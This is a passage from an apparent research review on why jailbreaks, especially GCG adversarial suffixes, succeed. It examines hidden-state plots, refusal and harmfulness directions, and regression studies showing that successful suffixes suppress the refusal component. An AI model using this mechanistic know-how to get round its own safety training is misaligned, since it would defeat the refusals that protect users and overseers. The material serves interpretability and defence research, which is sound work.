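Subtracting each query's hidden state without the attack from its hidden state with the attack avoids comparing different queries. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, did this for Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B. They applied 25 types of jailbreak, ranging from role-play and poems to GCG suffixes, to 352 harmful queries. A jailbreak is any change to a prompt that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For each model, they selected 12 to 14 types that worked reasonably well and ran PCA on the differences in a middle layer. They published the study at EACL in March 2026, but the models are from 2023 and early 2024.

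They took the states at what they call the last instruction token. Elsewhere in the paper, they say this token is the tag that ends the instruction. That would make it part of the chat template, so it would be the same with and without the jailbreak.

The differences cluster by jailbreak type. This is expected for types that wrap every query in the same text, but GCG also forms a cluster, even though each query had its own suffix and the suffixes have no readable meaning. The GCG result covers three models. The researchers excluded GCG for MPT-7B because it succeeded on only 13% of queries, and even that figure was probably too high. In the other three models, many different suffixes changed the hidden state in a similar way, which group averages like those of Lin and colleagues cannot show.

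This similarity may not be what makes the suffixes work. The colours in the plots show the type of jailbreak, not whether it succeeded, and types that cluster together can have very different success rates. On Vicuna-13B, for example, poems cluster with "distractors", which hide the request among innocent writing tasks, but poems succeeded on 33% of queries and distractors on 79%.

GCG prompts also look alike because they all end in gibberish. Prompts with random suffixes might form the same cluster, but the plots don't include any. Surface form can matter more than content in such plots. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), malicious prompts clustered with harmless versions that kept the same structure.

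PCA can also hide what different jailbreaks have in common, because it begins by subtracting the average difference. Suppose one type of jailbreak moves every query by (1, 1, 0) and another by (1, 0, 1). With equal numbers of each, the average is (1, ½, ½), and subtracting it leaves (0, ½, −½) and (0, −½, ½). The two types now appear as opposite clusters, although both move queries by 1 along the first coordinate.

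The cosine similarity between these two movements is 0.5. When Ball and colleagues compared the average differences for the real jailbreak types, most cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6. The types therefore share a substantial component, which may matter more for a jailbreak's success than whatever sets GCG apart. The researchers caution that jailbreaks with dissimilar content could still work through similar processes, and they investigated this by measuring harmfulness and by adding and subtracting the average differences inside the models.

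### How safety training forms the clusters

The plots so far start from a model that already separates harmful queries from harmless ones. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how safety training produces the separation and how attacks get around it. For a state x, they calculated

τ(x) = ‖x − μᵤ‖ − ‖x − μₛ‖,

where μᵤ and μₛ are the mean states of unsafe and safe inputs. A positive value means that x is closer to the safe mean. In the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers.

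To study attacks, the researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial language. Each input combines a task with a string of symbols, and only certain combinations are unsafe, just as "design" is fine with "a cycle" but not with "a bomb". Safety training taught the model to output a special null token for unsafe inputs. To imitate adversarial suffixes, they appended vectors that they had optimised directly, without requiring them to match real tokens.

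The stronger the attack, the closer its states came to those of safe inputs. Jain and colleagues describe the two as "exceedingly similar", which is much closer than the halfway positions in the Llama plots. One reason may be that freely optimised vectors can produce states that no string of real tokens can. Like anchored plots, the measure τ can hide how far a query is from both centres. The query at (5, 0, 12) in the earlier example is 13 units from each centre, so its τ is 0, the same as for a query exactly between them.

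The proposed explanation is based on ΔW, the change that safety training makes to the weights of an MLP layer. In the artificial setting, ΔW strongly affected unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. It moved unsafe inputs mostly in directions that the old weights could not produce, which explains why they formed their own cluster. This cluster was also unusually narrow. A single direction accounted for about 62% of its variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

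ΔW had little effect on successful attacks, so the model processed them much as it processed safe inputs. If this account is right, increasing ΔW should strengthen refusal. When the researchers scaled ΔW beyond its trained size, the model trained with the weakest of their three methods became more robust to jailbreaks and still performed well on safe inputs. This makes the account plausible for the small transformer. For Llama, their evidence covers the clusters and the weights, but not how a GCG suffix affects them.

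### Plots from 2025 and 2026

Newer models can be difficult subjects for such plots because GCG often fails on them, which can leave few or no successful attacks to plot. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, reports that without the defence, GCG prompts succeeded 40% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 2% on Qwen3-8B and never on Qwen3-32B.

*LatentBreak* (2025) reports that on Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, successful GCG prompts formed compact clusters closer to the harmless region than the original queries were. This broadly agrees with the Llama 2 results, but the paper describes its analysis as preliminary. It suggests that prompt length may play a central role, partly because an attack that barely lengthens the prompt succeeded with only a small shift.

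Where a jailbreak appears can depend on the layer, so a plot of a single layer cannot establish where it lies in the model as a whole. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) plotted Llama-2-7B at layers 5, 10 and 15, with 150 prompts in each group. Successful jailbreaks resembled harmless queries at layer 5 but harmful ones by layer 15. In the final layer of the same model, Lin and colleagues found successful attacks about halfway to the harmless centre or beyond it. The two studies may have used different kinds of jailbreak, so their results may not trace a single path through the model.

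None of these plots shows how far successful attacks lie from the line between the harmful and harmless centres. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, provides some evidence by measuring separation in the full space of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024. Xu attached an optimised suffix to each of 800 harmful queries and averaged the hidden states of the first eight tokens of each reply. The measure of separation was the squared distance between two group means divided by the groups' combined scatter. At layer 9, it was:

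- 0.275 between successful attacks and refusals
- 0.253 between successful attacks and ordinary answers to benign prompts
- 0.568 between refusals and those ordinary answers.

If the three groups were equally scattered, these numbers would be proportional to the squared distances between their means. Measured along the line from the mean of the refusals to the mean of the ordinary answers, the mean of the successful attacks would be 52% of the way, close to the halfway positions on the Llama models. But it would also lie off that line by nearly half the line's length. Xu describes the successful attacks as the more diffuse group, and if they were more scattered than both of the others, their mean would be even farther from the line.

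This suggests that successful attacks form a group of their own rather than a mixture of the other two. But the evidence is thin, because only 47 attacks succeeded and Xu used 33 of them to calculate the separation. The states also come from the replies, so they reflect the words the model had already written.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) plotted queries on named axes instead of principal components. They had language models write pairs of stories that contrast a concept with its opposite, such as honest work towards a goal and cheating to collect the reward. Each of the 1,036 axes was the difference between the mean hidden states of the two sets of stories. For each query, they drew an arrow from its state without a GCG suffix to its state with one, both at the last template token. They did this for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

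The largest shifts were towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. This is compatible with the movement towards harmless queries on the Llama 2 models. A successfully attacked query and a harmless query both lead to an answer, so they may be close together on an axis that reflects whether the model will refuse, but far apart on one that reflects what the answer will contain.

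The axis names deserve some caution. The researchers chose all 1,036 concepts for their relevance to AI safety and alignment, so the largest shifts were bound to have safety-related names. Scherbakov and colleagues also acknowledge that a strong reading on one axis may come from a different concept with a similar direction.

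## What measurements along the refusal direction show

A plot shows only that a suffix moved a query. Measuring hidden states along the refusal direction tests more directly whether that movement is related to refusal, and researchers have now done this for tens of thousands of suffixes.

### Why a named direction can be tested

Measurements along the refusal direction leave less room for interpretation than plots of hidden states. If a plot shows suffixed queries between two clusters, readers can disagree about whether they are half harmless or a separate group. Researchers compute the refusal direction r from plain harmful and harmless queries, before they look at any suffixed ones. If suffixes work by suppressing refusal, then for a query with hidden state x, successful suffixes should lower x · r more than random or failed ones do. If the group averages don't show this pattern, that is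 enough to refute the explanation.

Researchers can also check whether the direction affects behaviour. Arditi and colleagues removed it from every hidden state x, at all layers and tokens, with

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. Their 13 models then refused far fewer harmful queries. Adding r at a single layer had the opposite effect, and the models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

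These tests show that the direction can control refusal. They don't show that suffixes work through it, which requires measuring prompts that contain suffixes.

### One suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat

Arditi and colleagues made this measurement on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model, using a single adversarial suffix that worked on many queries. They took 128 harmful queries that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a freshly drawn random suffix of the same length. For comparison, they ran 128 harmless queries that the model answered. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

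The cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the harmful queries alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless queries. The random suffixes also added length and gibberish, so these can't explain the fall. Most of the plots could not rule out that explanation.

This fall goes further than the halfway positions that Lin and colleagues found. The studies used different models, layers and directions, and the choice of suffix may also matter. Arditi and colleagues picked one that worked across many queries, and such a suffix probably suppresses refusal more than a typical one.

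The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one model and one suffix. The drop in cosine they measured also doesn't by itself show that the refusal component shrank, because the cosine can fall when a suffix only adds something unrelated, as suffix B did in the earlier example. Their measurements of attention heads, which use projections instead, suggest that the component did shrink.

### Jailbreaks that lower harmfulness by different amounts

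Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery made a similar measurement for many types of jailbreak on the four models from their PCA plots. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one that kept most of the words and sentence structure. Their harmfulness direction is the average difference between the activations for the two versions, taken in a middle layer at the tag that ends the instruction. They then measured how much each successful jailbreak changed the cosine similarity between the activation at that tag and this direction.

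In one Vicuna-13B example without a jailbreak, the cosine was low at the start of the question, rose steeply towards the end and was still high when the refusal began. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the cosine at the end of the instruction. The reductions were largest on Vicuna-13B and smallest on MPT-7B.

However, larger reductions in the cosine did not consistently correspond to higher success rates. Poems and distractors tended to produce the largest reductions, yet poems succeeded on only 30% of queries with Qwen1.5-14B. The "evil confidant" role-play jailbreak lowered the cosine less but succeeded on 96.88% of queries with the same model. The researchers reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over all tokens of the instruction. They suggest that a model may still detect harm but fail to refuse, or that its tendency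 to follow instructions may outweigh its tendency to refuse.

The mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured reductions only for successful jailbreaks but calculated success rates from all attempts. Suppose a model complies whenever the cosine falls by at least 0.3. If a poem lowers it by 0.5 on a third of queries and by 0.1 on the rest, the poem succeeds only on that third, where the average reduction is 0.5. If a persona lowers it by 0.3 on every query, the persona always succeeds, but its average reduction is only 0.3. The poem appears to suppress harmfulness more even though it succeeds less often, and yet the reduction alone determines success in this example. Testing whether the reduction matters requires measuring failed attempts too.

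The name "harmfulness direction" can also mislead. Adding this direction to harmless questions made the models refuse them, so at the tag that ends the instruction it behaves much like a refusal direction. This is partly why the researchers included the version averaged over all tokens.

### Separating push from orthogonal shift

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured both failed and successful attacks on a much larger scale. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B), with 100 suffixes for each of the 100 JailbreakBench queries. They then tested each suffix on the 99 queries it was not made for, which gives 990,000 query-suffix pairs per model. A language model judged the replies, and a human check of 2,000 of them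 agreed with 98.65% of its verdicts.

Let a be the hidden state for a query alone and a′ the state for the same query with a suffix, both at the end of the instruction and at the layer that gave the refusal direction r. The researchers defined three quantities:

refusal connectivity = a · r

suffix push = a · r − a′ · r

orthogonal shift = ‖(a′ − p(a′)) − (a − p(a))‖, where p(a) = (a · r / ‖r‖²) r

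Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the query alone expresses the refusal direction r, and the push is how much the suffix reduces it. The function p(a) gives the part of a state that lies along r, so the orthogonal shift is how far the state moves in all other directions combined.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, r was (4, 3) and the query alone was at (6, 2). Its refusal connectivity is 6 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 30. The table shows what happens with suffixes A and B from that example and a third suffix, C:

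| Suffix | State with suffix | Dot product with r | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| B | (12, −6) | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| C | (5, −5) | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Suffix A moves the query by (−4, −3), which is −r, so the orthogonal shift is 0. Suffix B moves it by (6, −8), which is perpendicular to r, so the push is 0. Suffix C moves it both along r and perpendicular to r. Dividing its push by the length of r gives a distance of 25/5 = 5 along the refusal direction, and the orthogonal shift is also 5, so the full distance moved is √(5² + 5²) = √50.

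Unlike the cosine, which is the same for A and B, the push shows whether a suffix removes the refusal component.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also repeated the cosine measurement on all four models. Each model's three most successful suffixes lowered the cosine substantially, while its three least successful ones lowered it only slightly. GCG had optimised all of these suffixes, so this comparison controls for optimisation, which a comparison with random suffixes can't do. But it covers only the extremes, so the regressions on all the pairs are more informative.

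### Which quantities predict success

The researchers used logistic regression, which models the log-odds that a suffix succeeds on a query. The joint version is roughly

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ · connectivity + β₂ · push + β₃ · shift + products of these in pairs + query effect + suffix effect.

The query effect allows for some queries being easier to break than others for reasons the three quantities don't capture, and the suffix effect does the same for suffixes. The researchers rescaled each quantity to a standard deviation of 1, so increasing a quantity with coefficient β by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^β, if everything else stays the same.

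The table gives the coefficients from regressions on one quantity at a time ("alone") and on all three together ("joint"). Estimates marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
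| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by the measured quantities | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| Variance explained with query and suffix effects | 84% | 87% | 83% | 66% |

Push is the most consistent predictor of whether a suffix succeeds. If a suffix has a 1% chance of success on some query, increasing push by one standard deviation would raise that chance to about 3.5% on Llama-3.2-1B, where push has the smallest coefficient, and to about 26% on Llama-2-7B.

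This supports the claim that successful suffixes reduce the refusal component, with far more evidence than one suffix on one model. But the researchers measured the push just before the model replied, when its state probably already reflected whether it was about to refuse. Push and success would therefore likely be strongly associated even if the suffix acted mainly on something earlier that in turn affects refusal.

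On Llama-3.2-1B, the measured quantities account for only 19% of the variance. Differences between particular queries and suffixes account for a further 47%.

Similarity between queries explains far less of a suffix's success on new queries than how far the suffix pushes them away from refusal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the original and new queries, first with the attacked model's hidden states and then with a separate model built to compare sentences. Similarity had a statistically significant positive effect in every case, but with 990,000 observations even tiny effects are significant, and it explained only 0.0% to 4.8% of the variance in success. A suffix made for a query about fraud may therefore work on one about malware if it pushes both away from refusal.

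Push and connectivity again predicted success when suffixes made on Llama-3.2-1B were tried on Qwen2.5-3B, with coefficients of 1.34 and −1.26. No measurement significantly predicted success for suffixes made on Qwen and tried on Llama, probably because very few of those attacks succeeded.

### Queries that start closer to the harmless side

On Vicuna-13B, queries with low refusal connectivity were easier to jailbreak. On the other three models, connectivity alone did not predict jailbreak success, but on two of them connectivity became predictive once the regression also included push.

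The definitions help explain this change. The refusal component that remains after adding the suffix is

a′ · r = connectivity − push.

If success depended only on this remainder, the log-odds would be

c − k × (connectivity − push) = c − k × connectivity + k × push.

The joint results are compatible with a simple account in which the model complies when too little of the refusal component is left. For the same push, a query that starts with a weaker refusal component ends with a weaker one. Connectivity would therefore have a negative coefficient and push a positive one. The coefficients have these signs in the joint regression for all four models, although connectivity is not significant on Llama-3.2-1B.

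This supports the earlier concern that part of the gap between failed and successful attacks in a plot may exist before the attack. The effect could be large on Vicuna-13B. On Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues found a gap of 30 percentage points, but the estimate for connectivity alone is close to zero, so uneven starting points may explain little of that gap.

That estimate is quite uncertain, however, because each model's 990,000 pairs contain only 100 queries, which gives connectivity only 100 different values. Lin and colleagues also attacked each query with a suffix made for it, whereas these regressions cover only suffixes made for other queries.

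The regressions include all 100 queries, some of which Vicuna answers harmfully even without a suffix. Those queries would count as successes for many suffixes that did nothing. Part of the connectivity effect on Vicuna may therefore reflect which queries the model refuses without a suffix, rather than which refusals a suffix can overcome.

Plotting successful and failed suffixes for the same query can avoid the problem of uneven starting points. This study tested thousands of suffixes on each query, so it has enough data for such a plot. The query effects in the regression serve a similar purpose.

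### Movement that an anchored plot leaves out

An anchored plot can omit the orthogonal shift. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the suffix moved the query from the harmful centre to (5, 0, 12). An anchored plot shows the 5-unit push but not the 12-unit orthogonal shift.

An anchored plot shows movement perpendicular to the refusal direction if that movement follows the plot's second axis. But the hidden space has thousands of perpendicular directions, and the plot shows at most one or two.

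Movement orthogonal to the refusal direction, which these measurements omit, seems to be related to success. In regressions with orthogonal shift as the only predictor, a larger shift went with a higher chance of success on all four models, although the effect on Vicuna-13B was tiny. Adding push and connectivity to the regression lowered the coefficient on all four models and made it negative on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. Suffixes that push strongly away from refusal probably also tend to move the state a long way in other directions, which would explain much of the original association.

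It is therefore unclear whether orthogonal movement helps an attack. The orthogonal shift measures only distance, so two suffixes that move a query in opposite directions perpendicular to refusal can have the same shift, even if one helps the attack and the other hinders it. Because the study compares only optimised suffixes, it also doesn't show how much of the shift would occur with any added text.

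### Whether one direction is enough

All of these measurements assume that refusal depends mainly on one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradients, rather than subtracting means, to search for directions that meet three conditions: adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless queries, removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, and removing it leaves the answers to harmless queries unchanged.

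They found many such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions form cones, which are sets of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another. In every model they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions. Directions drawn from the larger cones controlled refusal less reliably, especially in smaller models.

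Perpendicular directions may still depend on each other. When the researchers removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the ordinary one, the ordinary one became weaker in later layers, because the network's nonlinear steps mix the two. They therefore proposed a stricter test, which counts two directions as representationally independent if removing either one leaves the hidden states' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this standard and still controlled refusal much better than random vectors. Removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they involve more than one mechanism.

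A toy example shows why this matters for measuring suffixes. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the model refuses whenever their sum exceeds 6. Harmful queries are at (5, 2), so the model refuses them, and harmless queries are at (1, 2), so it answers them. The refusal direction is (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0), which involves only the first coordinate. But the second coordinate also affects refusal. Setting it to zero in a harmful query lowers the sum to 5, so the model complies. Adding 4 to it in a harmless query raises the sum to 7, so the model refuses.

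Suppose that a suffix moves a harmful query from (5, 2) to (5, 0). The attack succeeds with a push of 0 and an orthogonal shift of 2. Plain harmful and harmless queries have the same average position along any direction perpendicular to r, so comparing their means at that layer and token cannot reveal an attack route perpendicular to r.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that would lower activation along an additional, independent direction and found some that did, with a success rate of 36%. This shows that suffixes can have this effect, but not that ordinary GCG suffixes do, because the search aimed for it. They also caution that they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

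Later work suggests that the direction found depends on the kind of refusal studied. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any one of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. On Gemma-2-9B, each made the model refuse at least 92% of both the queries it should refuse and the ones it should answer. The style of refusal did differ. For instance, the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions produced warnings about illegality.

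Removing directions gave different results. On Gemma-2-9B, removing a direction computed from a single category reversed at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of queries, while removing one computed from all 11 categories reversed 81%. This suggests that the categories share a component that a single category's direction captures poorly. However, these figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing the direction for general safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals. The removal results therefore deserve less weight than the others.

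The most direct recent test supports the view that a single direction controls safety refusals. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) added or removed between one and five directions at once in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For harmful queries, one direction was enough both to cause refusal and to suppress it, and using more made little difference. When a model refused harmless queries because it had been instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not give reliable control.

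Wang and colleagues also found that different methods produced distinct directions that controlled safety refusals about equally well. This is consistent with the findings of Wollschläger and colleagues, since one direction can be enough to control refusal without being the only one that can. The refusal direction therefore seems a reasonable measure for the small chat models in most suffix studies. A large shift away from refusal along this direction is good evidence that a suffix has weakened refusal, but a small shift doesn't show that refusal is intact.

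The refusal direction is probably a poorer measure for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that refusal passes through a bottleneck of 8 to 15 dimensions. Removing one direction disabled refusal in OLMo, but removing any single direction did not disable it in GPT-OSS, whose refusal is spread across its written reasoning.

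*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) likewise found that refusal in reasoning models depends on both the hidden states and the reasoning text. Changing the hidden states had less effect when the researchers kept the original reasoning than when they let the model rewrite it. In such models, a measurement at the last template token comes before the reasoning, so it can miss a refusal that develops only as the model writes.

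## Whether the model still registers the query as harmful

Two early results on suffixes appear to conflict. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that adding a suffix to harmful queries suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat to about its level for harmless ones. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) could still tell harmful instructions from harmless ones by Vicuna-13B's hidden states when the prompt included a suffix. If the refusal direction represents harm, the first result suggests that the suffix keeps the model from registering it. The second suggests that the model registers the harm and answers anyway.

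### Harmfulness in Vicuna-13B

Zou, Phan and colleagues paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench with 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair and ran PCA on the differences. They used the first component, v, as the harmfulness direction and scored each state x as x · v. By default they read the hidden state at the last token before the model's reply. Arditi and colleagues measured at the same token, so the choice of token does not explain the conflict.

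The score classified more than 90% of held-out instructions correctly, even with a hand-written jailbreak or a GCG suffix, although both attacks changed the model's behaviour. In a separate test on 500 instructions, half of them harmful, Vicuna-13B refused 99% of the harmful ones without an attack, 65% with the hand-written jailbreak and 16% with the suffix.

These figures give a rough lower limit on how often the model answered a query whose hidden state was still classified as harmful. If the classification test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions, accuracy above 90% means that fewer than 20% of the harmful ones were misclassified, even if every error was of that kind. More than 80% were therefore classified as harmful, but the model refused only 16%. If the two tests used similar queries, the model answered at least 64% of harmful queries despite this classification.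 Zou and colleagues conclude that the model must have complied for some reason other than mistaking the instructions for harmless ones.

But accuracy can stay high even when a suffix moves harmful queries a long way toward the harmless ones. Suppose that harmful queries score 10 on average and harmless ones 0, with the boundary at 5. A suffix that lowers every harmful query to 6 moves them, on average, 40% of the way to the harmless average without causing any errors. The result is therefore compatible with the later finding by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery that effective jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity with a harmfulness direction in the same model.

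The two sets of instructions differ in style as well as harmfulness. AdvBench consists of short commands, while ShareGPT contains all kinds of messages that people typed to a chatbot. The direction v may partly capture this difference in style, which a suffix would not remove.

A second experiment supports this result. The researchers added v to states with a positive score and subtracted it from states with a negative one. Refusals of harmful queries with the suffix rose from 16% to 83%, and the model still answered 92% of harmless instructions. If the suffix had given most harmful queries a negative score, this change would have made the model even more likely to answer them.

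### Queries for which harm and refusal come apart

Models nearly always refuse harmful queries and answer harmless ones, so ordinary examples cannot show whether a model represents harm separately from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore collected harmful queries that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" They studied the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

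They first observed that removing the chat template tokens after the user's message reduced refusals of AdvBench queries from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2-7B, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2-7B. They counted refusals with a phrase list, so not all of the other replies were harmful. For example, when asked for a tutorial on tricking people into doing things against their will, Llama-2 began an article about magicians. Still, the drop suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms at the closing template tokens, after the model has processed the whole query.

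To find out what the hidden states represent before and after those tokens, the researchers computed two centres at each layer, one for refused harmful queries and one for accepted harmless queries. They then scored each exceptional query by

s(x) = cos(x, centre of refused harmful) − cos(x, centre of accepted harmless).

A positive score means that x is closer to the refused harmful queries. They computed the centres and scores separately for the last instruction token and the last template token. On average, the exceptional queries fell on these sides:

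| Query | Closer at the last instruction token to | Closer at the last template token to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful queries | Accepted harmless queries |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless queries | Refused harmful queries |

The hidden states group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last template token. The grouping by refusal appears in early layers on Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers on Llama-2. The researchers also tested the two tokens before the end of the instruction and every template token after it. The last instruction token was the only position where both accepted harmful queries and refused harmless queries grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

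Some of the grouping at the last instruction token may come from the datasets. The refused harmless queries come from XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming words, and other XSTest questions helped define the harmless centre. The accepted harmful queries also come partly from the same datasets as the refused harmful queries. Queries from the same dataset could sit close together because they share phrasing, or even a final punctuation mark. But phrasing can't explain why the same prompts move to the other group a few tokens later, at the last template token. The evidence for grouping by refusal at that token is therefore stronger than the evidence for grouping by harm at the last instruction token.

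### Two directions and a reversed question

Zhao and colleagues next computed a direction at each position:

harmfulness direction = (mean of harmful queries) − (mean of harmless queries), at the last instruction token

refusal direction = (mean of refused queries) − (mean of accepted queries), at the last template token

On Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1, which means that only about 1% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. For comparison, held-out refused queries had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and accepted queries had an average of −0.14.

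Yet adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states of harmless queries can make a model refuse them. Llama-3-8B refused up to 94% of these queries with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. Given these results, both directions could still represent the same thing, stored differently at different tokens.

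To separate them, Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which a harmful request calls for an agreeing word and a harmless request calls for a refusing one:

1. They inserted an instruction into a prompt that states what a user wants and then asks whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Without any intervention, the model answers "No" for harmless instructions and "Certainly" for harmful ones.
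3. For harmless instructions, they added one of the two directions to the hidden states and checked whether "No" changed to "Certainly".
4. For harmful instructions, they subtracted one of the directions and checked whether "Certainly" changed to "No".

Adding a direction to a harmless instruction should change the answer to "Certainly" if the direction represents harm, but leave it at "No" if the direction represents the start of a refusal. On Qwen2-7B, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful instructions changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The researchers report similar results with other wordings of the question and on Llama-3-8B.

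Changing the hidden state along the harmfulness direction changes the model's answers to questions about harm, while changing it along the refusal direction mainly affects whether the reply sounds like a refusal. This is causal evidence that the two directions do different things.

The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to every token in the prompt, so part of the contrast could come from this difference in position. However, adding the refusal direction to the instruction's tokens alone had almost no effect, so it did not act like the harmfulness direction there either. The researchers also had to adapt the wording to each model, because these small models sometimes responded to the instruction instead of the question.

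The direction that represents harmfulness at the last instruction token seems to vary with the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each category of risk in Qwen2-7B. The one for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. In the reversed-question test, subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence changed the answer to "No" for every instruction in that category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so for 52%. A query may therefore score low on a general harmfulness direction only because that direction captures its kind of harm poorly.

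### Harmfulness scores with GCG suffixes

The researchers then examined successful jailbreaks, calculating two scores for each prompt. The harmfulness score is the average of s(x) over all layers at the last instruction token. The refusal score is the same average at the last template token, with s(x) calculated using the centres for refused and accepted queries.

With GCG suffixes, the refusal score generally fell below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. A classifier based on the sign of the harmfulness score still flagged at least 91% of these prompts on each of the three models. When the attack instead rewrote the request to persuade the model, the harmfulness score sometimes fell below zero too.

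Fine-tuning can also make a model comply with harmful queries without much change in their harmfulness scores. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant replies. The models began to answer harmful queries outside the training set, but the harmfulness scores for those queries hardly changed.

The meaning of the GCG result depends on which token counts as the last instruction token when the prompt has a suffix. Zhao and colleagues define it as the last token of the user's instruction, followed only by the template's special tokens. By that definition, it is the final token of the suffix, although they do not state this explicitly. If they had used the last token of the original query instead, the result would be uninformative, because a suffix cannot change the hidden states of the tokens before it.

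The score often didn't fall at the end of the suffix, which is informative because it could have. But this measurement is harder to interpret than the one for ordinary queries, because the two centres come from queries that end in ordinary words, while GCG prompts usually end in gibberish. The score also reflects only which centre is nearer, so a state with a cosine of 0.32 to the harmful centre and 0.30 to the harmless one scores 0.02 and counts as harmful, even though it resembles neither group.

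Zhao and colleagues do not report the most useful comparison, a harmless query with the same suffix. If that query also scored as harmful, the score would reflect the suffix rather than the request. Their finding is good evidence that refusal can drop sharply without an equal fall in the harmfulness score, but weaker evidence that the score still measures harm at such an unusual token.

### Why overlap with harmless queries is weak evidence

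These results show that the usual reading of the plots is circular. At the last template token, a successfully attacked query may resemble harmless queries because the model is about to answer both. Researchers select successful attacks by checking that the model answered, then find that the hidden states of the attacked queries resemble those of other queries the model answers. This similarity would appear whether or not the suffix changed how the model represents harm.

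A small example shows how completely a plot could miss the difference. Suppose that two coordinates matter at the last template token. The first is 10 if the model is about to refuse and 0 if it is about to answer. The second is 1 if the model registers harm and 0 if it does not. Refused harmful queries are then at (10, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0). If a suffix makes the model answer but leaves the registered harm intact, the attacked query is at (0, 1). Its position along the acceptance direction, from 0% at the harmful centre to 100% at the harmless one, is

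1 − (0 × 10 + 1 × 1) / (10² + 1²) = 1 − 1/101 ≈ 99%.

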